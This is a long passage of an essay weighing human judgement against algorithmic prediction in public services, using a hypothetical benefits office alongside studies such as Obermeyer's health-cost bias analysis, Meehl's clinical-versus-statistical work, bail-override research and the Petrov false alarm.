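Bloom's objection is strongest against decisions that rest on sharing somebody's feelings. He recommends instead what he calls rational compassion, which means wanting others to do well and then working out coolly how to help. Nussbaum's compassion could survive most of his criticism, since someone can judge that a stranger's trouble is serious and undeserved without sharing his feelings. The criticism would do more damage to Halpern's view, in which a doctor's attention depends on being moved by the patient. She could reply that a doctor sees only one patient at a time. The caseworker, though, is partly deciding who gets the office's limited time, so if sympathy leads her to give one claimant more of it, others get less.

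The best reply to Bloom is that people can educate their emotions. When empathy fails to grow with the number of people in need, the cause sometimes seems to be motive rather than a fixed limit. In 2011 Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne showed people either one child refugee or eight. People who expected to be asked for money felt less compassion for the eight than for the one, but those who expected no request didn't show this pattern. It seems that people suppressed their compassion because they expected it to lead them to give money. If so, a caseworker with a long queue has the same motive to suppress hers every day, and giving her fewer files might do as much for her compassion as any training.

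Bloom can answer that if we need reason to correct our feelings, we might as well use reason from the start. But reasoning has to start from something that matters. When the caseworker compares the moving letter with the two-word note, she asks whether the second claimant might be in as much trouble as the first. She asks this because the first letter made her feel how bad such trouble can be, and she can apply what it taught her to people who don't make her feel anything.

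The office can help her do this. When a file moves her, she can write down which fact in it did so, as Van den Bruel and colleagues advise doctors to reflect on where their gut feelings come from. If the fact is that a close relative is in hospital, she can look for it in the files that did not move her, or phone and ask. If she can write down only that the letter was beautifully written, she has a reason to read the next file more slowly.

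## Who decides what the data are for?

A caseworker may notice the hospital letter and feel how much it matters, but is still working with a score that someone else asked for. The managers might instead have asked which claimants have trouble at home, and the same attendance records could have helped answer that.

Defenders of a human role can therefore argue that people always have to decide how data are used. Before a score affects anybody, someone has to choose what question to ask and how to measure the answer, including, for example, whether a claimant who arrives twenty minutes late has missed her appointment. Someone also has to judge how bad each kind of error would be and decide what the office will do about a high score. Another ten years of attendance records would improve the forecasts, but a person would still have to make these choices. David Hume made the general point in *A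 Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he complained that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step.

### Computers decide, or machines choose

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed at how seriously people took it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding from choosing. According to a short summary of the book from the Social Science Research Council, deciding is a computation that somebody could eventually program, while choosing comes from judgement, which can take account of emotions and other things that aren't mathematical.

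In his address to the G7 leaders, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, Pope Francis (2024) uses "choose" and "decide" the other way round. He says that a machine makes a "technical choice" among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inferences, while people can also decide, which takes practical wisdom.

| | What the machine does | What people do |
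|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum | Decides | Chooses |
| Francis | Chooses | Decides |

Weizenbaum and Francis both separate calculating how to reach an aim from setting the aim, and they disagree only about what to call them. When a satnav compares the routes to a hospital and picks the fastest, Weizenbaum would call this deciding and Francis would call it choosing. Neither would think the satnav had settled whether the driver should be at the hospital or at her appointment.

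Francis gives the example of a program that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve his sentence at home. It predicts whether he will commit the same crime again, and an unpaid parking fine from years ago may count against him. Francis objects that people can surprise us, and that a machine can't take this into account. In one way it can, since a prediction that a man is 80% likely to reoffend implies that one in five such men won't. But the prediction doesn't determine how much risk the judge should take for the sake of that one man, and this is the part Francis calls a decision.

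In practice, people often set an aim without noticing. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a lecture on Weizenbaum's book, mentions his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They didn't feel it was enough to oppose the bombing on moral grounds, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines as an alternative. They had accepted the generals' aim and looked for another way to achieve it. The scientists were able to question that aim, so the story is a warning against assuming that people will do so just because they can.

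### What a mistake costs

Economists have made the same separation mathematically. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start with the textbook account of a decision under uncertainty, in which someone picks the action $x$ that will do best on average:

$$\max_{x} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the state of the world, such as whether the claimant will turn up, and $s$ is a signal, such as her score. $F(\theta \mid s)$ gives the probability of each state once the office has seen the signal, and the payoff $u(x,\theta)$ measures how good it would be to take action $x$ in state $\theta$. Software supplies the probabilities. The textbook assumes that the decision-maker already knows the payoffs, but Agrawal and colleagues ask how she finds them out. They use "judgement" to mean working out the payoffs, which is narrower than deciding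 what a particular case calls for.

Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. The bank will approve a payment it knows is genuine and refuse one it knows is fraudulent. When it isn't sure, it also needs to know how bad it would be to embarrass an honest customer at the till, and how bad it would be to let a thief walk off with a television.

In their model, even a perfect prediction can be worthless without judgement. Suppose the benefits office can leave a claimant alone, which it values at 0, or send somebody to visit her. If she is about to miss an appointment, a visit might do good worth 5 or harm worth 10, and the office, not knowing which, treats them as equally likely. A visit is then worth −2.5 on average, so the office doesn't visit her even if it knows for certain that she will miss her appointment. But if someone works out whether visits to such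 people help, the office can visit only when they do, which is worth 2.5 on average.

When the office only has to choose between acting and not acting, the same reasoning gives a simple rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the claimant will miss her appointment, $c$ the cost of acting needlessly and $m$ the cost of failing to act when the office should have. If the office acts, it expects to lose $(1-p)c$, because its action was needless if she would have come anyway. If it does nothing, it expects to lose $pm$. So it should act when $(1-p)c$ is less than $pm$, which is the same as

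$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

Suppose the program has since revised the mother's score to 80, a probability of 0.8. The office is considering a sanction, which would stop her money, and a phone call to offer support. A needless sanction is a disaster for a family, while failing to sanction someone does the office little harm. A needless phone call also does little harm, but failing to call a family that needs support is a disaster for them. The numbers below are invented to reflect these differences.

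| | $c$ | $m$ | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | Don't sanction |
| Support call | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.2 | Call |

The same score is too low to justify a sanction and far higher than it needs to be to justify a phone call. Each decision depends only on how bad a needless action is relative to a failure to act, so the managers don't have to put a price on either error. They do have to choose a ratio, such as treating one needless sanction as being as bad as nine failures to sanction, and they can't work it out from the attendance records.

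Now suppose the child gets worse and the mother's score rises to 95. Under the rule, the office should sanction her, although she has a better excuse than before. The arithmetic is correct, but the office made a mistake earlier, when it counted a sanction as needless only if the claimant would have turned up. Sanctions are supposed to be for people who miss appointments without a good reason, and the program doesn't predict whether a claimant has a good reason. Raising $c$ would protect the mother, but it would also protect everyone who can't be bothered to come. The office has used absence as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for fault.

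### Health costs as a proxy for illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to pick the patients. The industry estimates that such software scores about 200 million people a year. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that one of the most widely used tools was badly biased against Black patients.

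Researchers can rarely examine commercial software in detail, but Obermeyer and colleagues had one program's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was predicting and the later medical records of patients at a large academic hospital. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. If a patient's score was in the top 3%, the hospital automatically put them forward for extra help. It asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

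The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill, but the Black patients were sicker. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

The software didn't use race as an input. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients' medical costs instead of their illnesses, the difference almost vanished. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. The software predicted costs accurately for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic,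 lower trust in doctors and discrimination by them. Whatever the causes, a program that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are, and predicting costs more accurately won't correct that.

So they trained three new programs in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table gives the results for the patients each program placed in the top 3%.

| What the program predicted | Black patients in the group (%) | Share of all patients' costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) |
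|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 |

Each target is a defensible measure of who would benefit most from extra help, but the choice of target nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until those on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

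They then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost and left the rest of the software unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, they hoped to build the change into a future version.

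*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the software would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is easy to measure and the software predicted it well. That is true of a check against costs, but Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with illnesses. Anyone with the records could have made this ordinary comparison, though someone first had to think of checking the scores against illness.

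The manufacturer had a sensible reason to predict future cost, because the extra help was partly meant to save money, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge. Calling that target a mistake assumes that the programme is mainly for sick people. This is easy to agree with, but the manufacturer could not have learned it from the data.

Family doctors, who saw patients one at a time, did little to correct the aim. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

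### Can software work out what people want?

Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can exercise judgement. They reasoned in 2019 that, apart from some rudimentary experiments, AI had no way of working out the payoffs in people's heads. That reason is out of date, because developers of language models now routinely show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to fit a function that can score answers nobody has compared.

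A program could do something similar with the caseworkers' past decisions. If the caseworkers sanctioned most claimants who scored above 60 and few who scored below it, they were acting as if $c/(c+m)$ were 0.6, which would make a needless sanction one and a half times as bad as a failure to sanction. The program could then apply this ratio to future decisions.

But the caseworkers may never have believed that. They may have been in a hurry or trying to meet a sanctions target. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how well she pursues it. A caseworker who likes sanctions and imposes them efficiently could behave exactly like one who hates them and gets every decision wrong. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, so inferring a caseworker's aims requires some assumption about how people make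 mistakes.

A new manager who watched the caseworkers in silence would face the same problem as a machine. She would deal with it by relying on what she knows about people and by asking questions, and a language model can do a good deal of both. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, treat payoffs as something one can learn only by experiencing a state. If so, the office will find out how much a sanction harms a family by imposing one and hearing what happened, and software could collect those reports too.

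Language models can also propose measures. If the managers asked one what to count instead of missed appointments, it might suggest the number of claimants nobody has spoken to for a month. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has developers ask whether their prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A model could easily raise that question for every new project, and would probably cite the now-famous health-spending case. The benefits office doesn't need a new concept, only somebody to point out that claimants can have good reasons for missing appointments. A model could therefore help even if Francis was right when he told the G7 that generative AI develops no new concepts and only rearranges what it finds, a claim that newer systems make hard to defend.

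### An ability or an authority?

If software can suggest good aims, people's role in choosing aims can't rest on their being the only ones able to think of them. But people may still be the only ones entitled to adopt an aim. The lawyer who drafts a bill may understand it better than any member of parliament, but it becomes law only when parliament passes it, and the members' right to vote doesn't depend on their being cleverer than the lawyer.

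Readers of Weizenbaum have found both ideas in his book. *The Limits of Computation* connects the book with the view that human thought can't be reduced to logical functions, which is a claim about ability. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, takes it to be about tasks that "ought to be done only by humans", whether or not a computer could do them. The book supports Buchanan's reading when it discusses John McCarthy's question about what judges know that we can't tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought it obscene even to ask. He didn't think a computer with the same knowledge as a judge would be entitled to judge anyone.

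Francis also doesn't separate ability from authority. He says that people are "capable of deciding", which is about ability, and that decisions "must always be left to the human person", which is about authority. The second claim could still hold even if machines became capable of deciding, because he bases it on human dignity and on people's need to make decisions about their own lives.

A utilitarian will ask why people should keep this authority if software would set better aims. But showing that its aims are better requires a standard of what is better, and people who disagree about the aims will often disagree about the standard too. This doesn't prove that people must have the last word, but it does mean that good test results alone can't justify giving software the authority, because whoever designs the tests has to assume an answer to part of what is in dispute.

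Authority isn't much use without some ability. Managers who sign whatever list of aims a language model gives them have set the aims only formally. To really set them, they must understand the list well enough to see what it leaves out, and be willing to send it back. People can also use full authority badly. People chose to predict health costs, and the whole industry did much the same. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading tools, it judged them by how well they predicted costs.

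"People should decide" also does not specify which people. In paragraphs 104 and 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV discusses what such tools measure and who sets their values. In the health case, a company chose the measure, hospitals bought the software, and patients with untreated diabetes had no say. Francis told the G7 that technology always involves "an arrangement of power", which lets some people act and prevents others from acting, and that it reflects the worldview of its makers.

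The threshold formula has the same gap, because $c$ and $m$ measure losses to somebody. Suppose the benefits office counts only its own losses. A needless sanction means an hour spent on the complaint, so the office sets $c$ at 1. Failing to sanction means more empty appointments, so it sets $m$ at 4. The threshold is then 0.2, and at a score of 80 the mother loses her money. She is spared in the earlier calculation only because somebody gave $c$ the value 9, which counts what the sanction would do to her family. The program runs equally well with either value, whether or not anybody has asked claimants, who know most about what a month without money does to them.

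## Do people in fact catch what tools miss?

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' forecasts of people's behaviour with those from simple formulas. He sided with the formulas, but he also gave the best example in the experts' favour. In it, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would lower the estimate, but the formula would still give 90%, because broken legs are too rare for anyone to have thought of including them.

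The child's illness is a reason to treat the claimant gently but not to doubt her score of 85, so hers isn't quite a broken-leg case. But if the child comes home on Monday and the appointment is on Thursday, she will probably turn up, and a caseworker who has heard the news will forecast better than the program. Most of the research concerns facts like the child's return, because researchers can check a forecast against what happened much more easily than they can check whether somebody was right to be gentle.

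### Why broken legs didn't save the experts

Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared people's forecasts with those of formulas. The forecasters were mostly clinical psychologists, predicting outcomes such as academic success or violent behaviour. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only some of the information the psychologists had.

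*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts clearly beat the formulas in only 6% to 16%. In the rest they did about equally well, which still favours the formula if it is cheaper. Meehl counted even fewer studies in the clinicians' favour, writing in a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that they made up at most 5% of the 136.

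The psychologist Gordon Allport had objected to predicting what a person will do from group statistics. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because he either will or he won't, and someone who knows him well may be able to tell which. That is true, but it helps the experts only if they can tell, and they mostly couldn't when they had the chance to do so in the studies.

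Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If one file in a hundred contains a broken leg, a person who spots them all improves her accuracy by at most one percentage point. She can easily lose more than that by finding broken legs that aren't there. A prison psychologist hears that a man has lost his mother, found God or met a new girlfriend, and any of these can seem decisive. Meehl's example works because everybody agrees that a broken leg will keep someone from going to the cinema, but very few facts about people have effects that are so widely agreed on.

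Experts also contradict themselves. In a 1970 experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that imitated that clinician's answers. He then gave the clinicians and the formulas new cases, and the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the people they imitated. Each formula contained only the clinician's own habits but applied them the same way every time, so the result shows how much accuracy the clinicians lost by being inconsistent. It doesn't show that clinicians never know anything extra, because Goldberg gave them only the test scores, which the formulas also had.

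People do better at gathering information than at combining it. In one of the early comparisons, the formula that won combined "facts" that were actually clinicians' vague impressions. The rule for family doctors also uses human judgement as an input, counting a gut feeling as one of four warning signs.

### A test for extra knowledge

A caseworker might forecast less accurately than the program because she gives too much weight to a claimant's tone of voice, yet still know something the program doesn't, such as which claimant's child has just come home. Comparing her accuracy with the program's would not reveal this knowledge. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test that can detect it by looking only at people whose inputs to the program are identical.

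Let $X$ be everything in a claimant's file, $\hat{Y}$ the caseworker's forecast and $Y$ what the claimant actually does. If the caseworker adds nothing to the file, then

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

which means that, once we know what is in the file, her forecast gives us no further help in guessing the outcome. She may still make different forecasts about two claimants with identical files, perhaps because she read one of them before lunch, but the differences will have nothing to do with who turns up.

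To test this, Alur and colleagues pair people whose files are identical. For each pair, a computer swaps the expert's two forecasts with 50% probability. It then counts the errors across all the pairs, and repeats the process many times. If the expert was only guessing between identical files, the swapped versions should do as well as her real forecasts about half the time. If her real forecasts had fewer errors than nearly all the swapped versions, she was probably using information that wasn't in the file.

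Here is a small example. Two claimants have the same file. The caseworker says that the first will come and the second won't, and she is right about both, so swapping her forecasts would turn two correct answers into two errors. If she had made the same forecast for both, or if both had come, swapping would change nothing. Say that 100 pairs include only six in which a swap would matter, and that she got five of these the right way round. Somebody guessing would get all six right one time in 64, and exactly five right six times in 64. The procedure settles ties at random, so half of the ties count:

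$$\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 6}{64} = \frac{4}{64} \approx 0.06$$

A guesser would therefore match or beat her about 6% of the time, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Alur and colleagues got these numbers when they compared 100 pairs of real patients, and the result became very clear with more pairs. They studied 3,617 people who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut, where a doctor had to decide whether to admit each one. The tool was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted. They counted a patient as needing hospital if she had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

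| Pairs compared | Doctors had it the right way round | Doctors had it the wrong way round | Chance that guessing would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | Under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | Under 0.1% |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | Under 0.1% |

(In the last row, 265 of the pairs are only nearly identical.) So the doctors could distinguish between patients who would have looked the same to any program using only those nine facts. One likely reason is that doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. The score leaves these drugs out, and a patient's records may too.

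Yet the doctors' decisions were right less often than a simple rule that admits everyone above a certain score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted (%) | Decisions that proved right (%) | Of those who needed hospital, share admitted (%) | Of those who didn't, share sent home (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever the doctor chooses | 86 | 55 | 99 | 24 |
| Score above 1 | 80 | 60 | 98 | 33 |
| Score above 2 | 73 | 66 | 97 | 43 |
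| Score above 7 | 40 | 79 | 73 | 84 |

The doctors admitted nearly everyone, presumably because sending home somebody who then bleeds to death is far worse than admitting somebody who didn't need to stay. Few hospitals would want the most accurate rule, because it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed to stay.

One weakness of the study is that admitting a patient may affect the outcome. Someone in a hospital bed is easier to operate on than someone at home, so the doctors may seem to have foreseen procedures that admission made more likely. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist usually decides on the procedure, and that they also counted patients who went home and came back. Both points reduce the problem but probably don't remove it.

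The test also needs pairs of identical cases, and long files are almost never identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that no program of a given type could usefully tell apart. Within each group they check whether the expert's judgement predicts the outcome, and they use it only where it does. A longer version, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), stresses that whether experts add information depends on the programs they are compared with. An office that compares its caseworkers with a nine-question score will probably find more human expertise than one that compares them with a language model that reads all the letters.

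*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applies the idea to college advisers who decide which students to help, a setting closer to a benefits office. It finds statistical and written evidence that the advisers act on information no algorithm had. But advisers and caseworkers are trying to change outcomes, so foreseeing them isn't enough. The study counts an action as expert only if it works, goes to the right students and does more good for them than for others. Passing the statistical test is necessary but not sufficient to meet this standard.

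### How real knowledge can make decisions worse

The emergency doctors show that a person can have extra information and still be right less often than a formula. To see how, suppose the benefits office has 1,000 claimants with a score of 85, and 850 of them will miss their appointments. The program predicts that all 1,000 will miss them, so the office gives their slots to other people. A caseworker may override the program and keep a slot open if she thinks the claimant will come.

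Of the 200 claimants she picks, 60 (30%) turn up, compared with 90 (about 11%) of the other 800. The claimants she picks are nearly three times as likely to come, so she would easily pass the test for extra knowledge. But by overruling the program on those 200, she corrects 60 of its errors and adds 140 new ones.

| Who decides | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Correct forecasts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
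| Program alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| Caseworker who overrides on a hunch | 200 | 60 | 140 | 770 |
| Caseworker who overrides only on definite news | 20 | 16 | 4 | 862 |

The caseworker in the last row overrides the program only when she has heard something like "the child came home on Monday". She catches far fewer of the program's errors, but she makes the office's forecasts better instead of worse. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right.

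If the two kinds of error aren't equally bad, overriding the program can turn out to be better. Suppose that turning away a claimant who has come across town is three times as bad as leaving a slot empty, so it counts as three points and an empty slot as one. The program alone turns away 150 people, for a total of 450 points. The caseworker with hunches turns away only 90, which adds up to 270 points, and leaves 140 slots empty, for a total of 410. Her overrides are now worth making, though her accuracy is still 77%. So an office can't tell from accuracy alone whether its staff override too often.

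The office could also use her hunches without letting her override the program. She would mark the 200 files, and the program would lower their chance of absence from 85% to 70%. The office would then decide what to do with each slot based on how the managers weigh the two errors.

### Judges and bail

The best evidence about overrides in public offices comes from bail decisions. In much of the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. The judge is supposed to base this decision mostly on how likely the defendant is to come to court and to avoid committing a crime while free.

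That forecast is hard to check, because defendants who are jailed have no chance to miss their court date. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) got around this by comparing lenient and strict judges, using records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City. They knew how the people released by lenient judges had behaved. They had a program choose which of those people to jail, until the share jailed matched that of the strict judges, and then compared the behaviour of those still free with that of the people the strict judges had released. In one simulation, the program could cut pretrial crime, which here mainly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in crime.

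Those figures compare a program with judges, while *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who had a program's recommendation and could override it. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

A judge who forecasts well may still override the program because she wants to release more people. To separate leniency from forecasting skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the program would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the program, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding at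 random.

The other 10% did better than the program. These judges had about as many years of experience as their colleagues, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They used the facts available to the program much as their colleagues did, so the difference seems to come from how they used other information. In a survey, they said they gave weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a violent crime.

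This is good evidence that some people catch what the tool misses, and that most people in the same job don't. But the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show who belongs to the 10%, so the city can't just assign the difficult cases to its best judges.

The judges also had little opportunity to observe the defendants. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked him nothing. A defender of human judgement can fairly say that this tests how well people read forms, though the caseworker in the benefits office mostly reads forms too.

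How an office presents a score also affects people's decisions. Judges in Kentucky already had a program's risk forecasts when the state added bail recommendations. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed the judges' decisions even where the forecasts stayed the same. A caseworker who sees "85" may therefore decide differently from one who sees "85: review", though both have the same information about the claimant.

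### People and AI together

Bail is only one kind of decision, and the risk scores in these courts were deliberately simple. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines a wider set of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

People with AI did better than people without it by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse, by 0.23, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explaining the AI's advice or stating its confidence made no significant difference, but the kind of task did. When people chose between fixed options, as a caseworker does, combining them with AI lowered performance by 0.27. When they made something, such as a text or a picture, the combination seemed to help, although there were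 too few of these experiments to be sure.

The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Two experiments with the same design show this pattern.

| Task | AI alone (%) | People alone (%) | Together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
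| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73 | 55 | 69 |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73 | 81 | 90 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI. If so, the people best able to catch a tool's errors are those who need it least, and their advantage will shrink as the tools improve. Giving people and AI separate parts of the job, instead of having both make the whole decision, could avoid this problem. Only three of the experiments tried this. On average it helped, but there was too little data to rule out chance.

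Most of these experiments predate the use of language models for such tasks. Newer trials in medicine at first showed much the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those with only their usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it.

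In 2025, Goh and colleagues published a trial that tested 92 doctors on how to manage patients' care, where there is often no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 did clearly better than doctors without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. The doctors benefited from the tool, but there was no sign that they added anything to it.

However, the doctors and GPT-4 read the same written cases, so nobody could notice that a patient was grey in the face or ask whether she took blood thinners. As in Goldberg's experiment, there were no broken legs to find. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues from Penda Health and OpenAI, instead studied real patients, in nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. The clinician examined the patient and typed notes, and a language model read the notes and warned her if something looked wrong. Clinicians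 with this tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool caught what people missed, but it could only work with what the clinician had noticed and written down.

How well a tool performs depends a good deal on who supplies the facts. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public a medical situation and asked them what was wrong and what they should do. Language models given the full description named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who talked to the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them, partly because they left out facts that the models needed. The models tested are old by now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. But the results fit the case of the caseworker who reads "no reason given" and picks up the phone,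 because a tool that does very well with a complete file may still need somebody to gather the missing facts.

### When can anyone trust a hunch?

Meehl's followers and their opponents disagreed for decades about whether expert intuition had any value. Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, wrote a paper with Klein, who had long studied people whose intuition seemed to work well. They were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

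Klein's best examples are firefighters and nurses. Commanders at a fire usually thought of only one plan, though he and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. The commanders recognised the situation from years of earlier fires, imagined how the plan would go, and carried it out unless they saw a problem. In another study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how.

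As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt confident that he could tell how each would turn out. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless. He still felt just as confident about the next candidate, and he called this the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that people develop skilled intuition only when their environment is regular enough to learn from and they have a real opportunity to learn its patterns, usually through prompt and clear feedback. Fires and infections follow patterns, and a nurse finds out within a day or two whether the baby was ill. An officer's career depends on many chance events, and his interviewer may not hear how it went for years. People can't tell from how sure they feel which of these situations they are in.

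Like the nurse, a caseworker gets quick feedback on some of her guesses. If she guesses that a claimant will come on Thursday, she will know by Friday, so with practice she could become good at forecasting attendance. But she seldom hears what a sanction did to a family, so the same practice won't teach her who will be harmed. Bail judges are in a worse position, because they hear only about the people they released and never learn when they have jailed someone harmless.

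The nurses' story also poses a problem for the capacity argument. When researchers asked about particular babies, the nurses identified a range of signs, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used these signs to train new nurses. The nurses had noticed something that no tool or textbook contained, but once they had put it into words, a program could have used it too. People may often catch what tools miss in this way, by noticing it first.

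Probably the most famous case of a person catching a machine's error is that of Stanislav Petrov, an officer at a Soviet early-warning centre. On 26 September 1983, a satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov had been instructed to report an attack to his superiors, but he correctly decided that it was a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

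According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm was that a real attack would have begun with a barrage of missiles, not five. The ground radar also showed nothing unusual. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) adds that the satellite system was fairly new and that he didn't completely trust it. This is the best kind of broken-leg case, in which someone knew a decisive fact that the system didn't take into account.

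The Petrov story proves that a person can catch a machine's catastrophic error. It can't show how often people do, because we remember Petrov for the outcome. Nor can it show whether he used good judgement or was just in the habit of doubting alarms, since an officer who disbelieved every alarm would have done just as well that night, but would have been useless in a real attack. Akarinohon's *Stanislav Petrov* mentions a 2013 interview in which Petrov said he was never sure the alarm was false. We also don't know that reporting it would have led to war, since his superiors might have had the same doubts.

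Five years later, the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the most advanced warships in the American navy, shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for an attacker. Anyone who counts Petrov as evidence for keeping people in such decisions also has to count the Vincennes as evidence against it. An engineer could have programmed the Soviet system to flag a launch of only five missiles as a possible false alarm. But she would have needed to think of that beforehand, while Petrov could think of it when it happened, which is a real advantage of having someone there.

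### What recorded outcomes leave out

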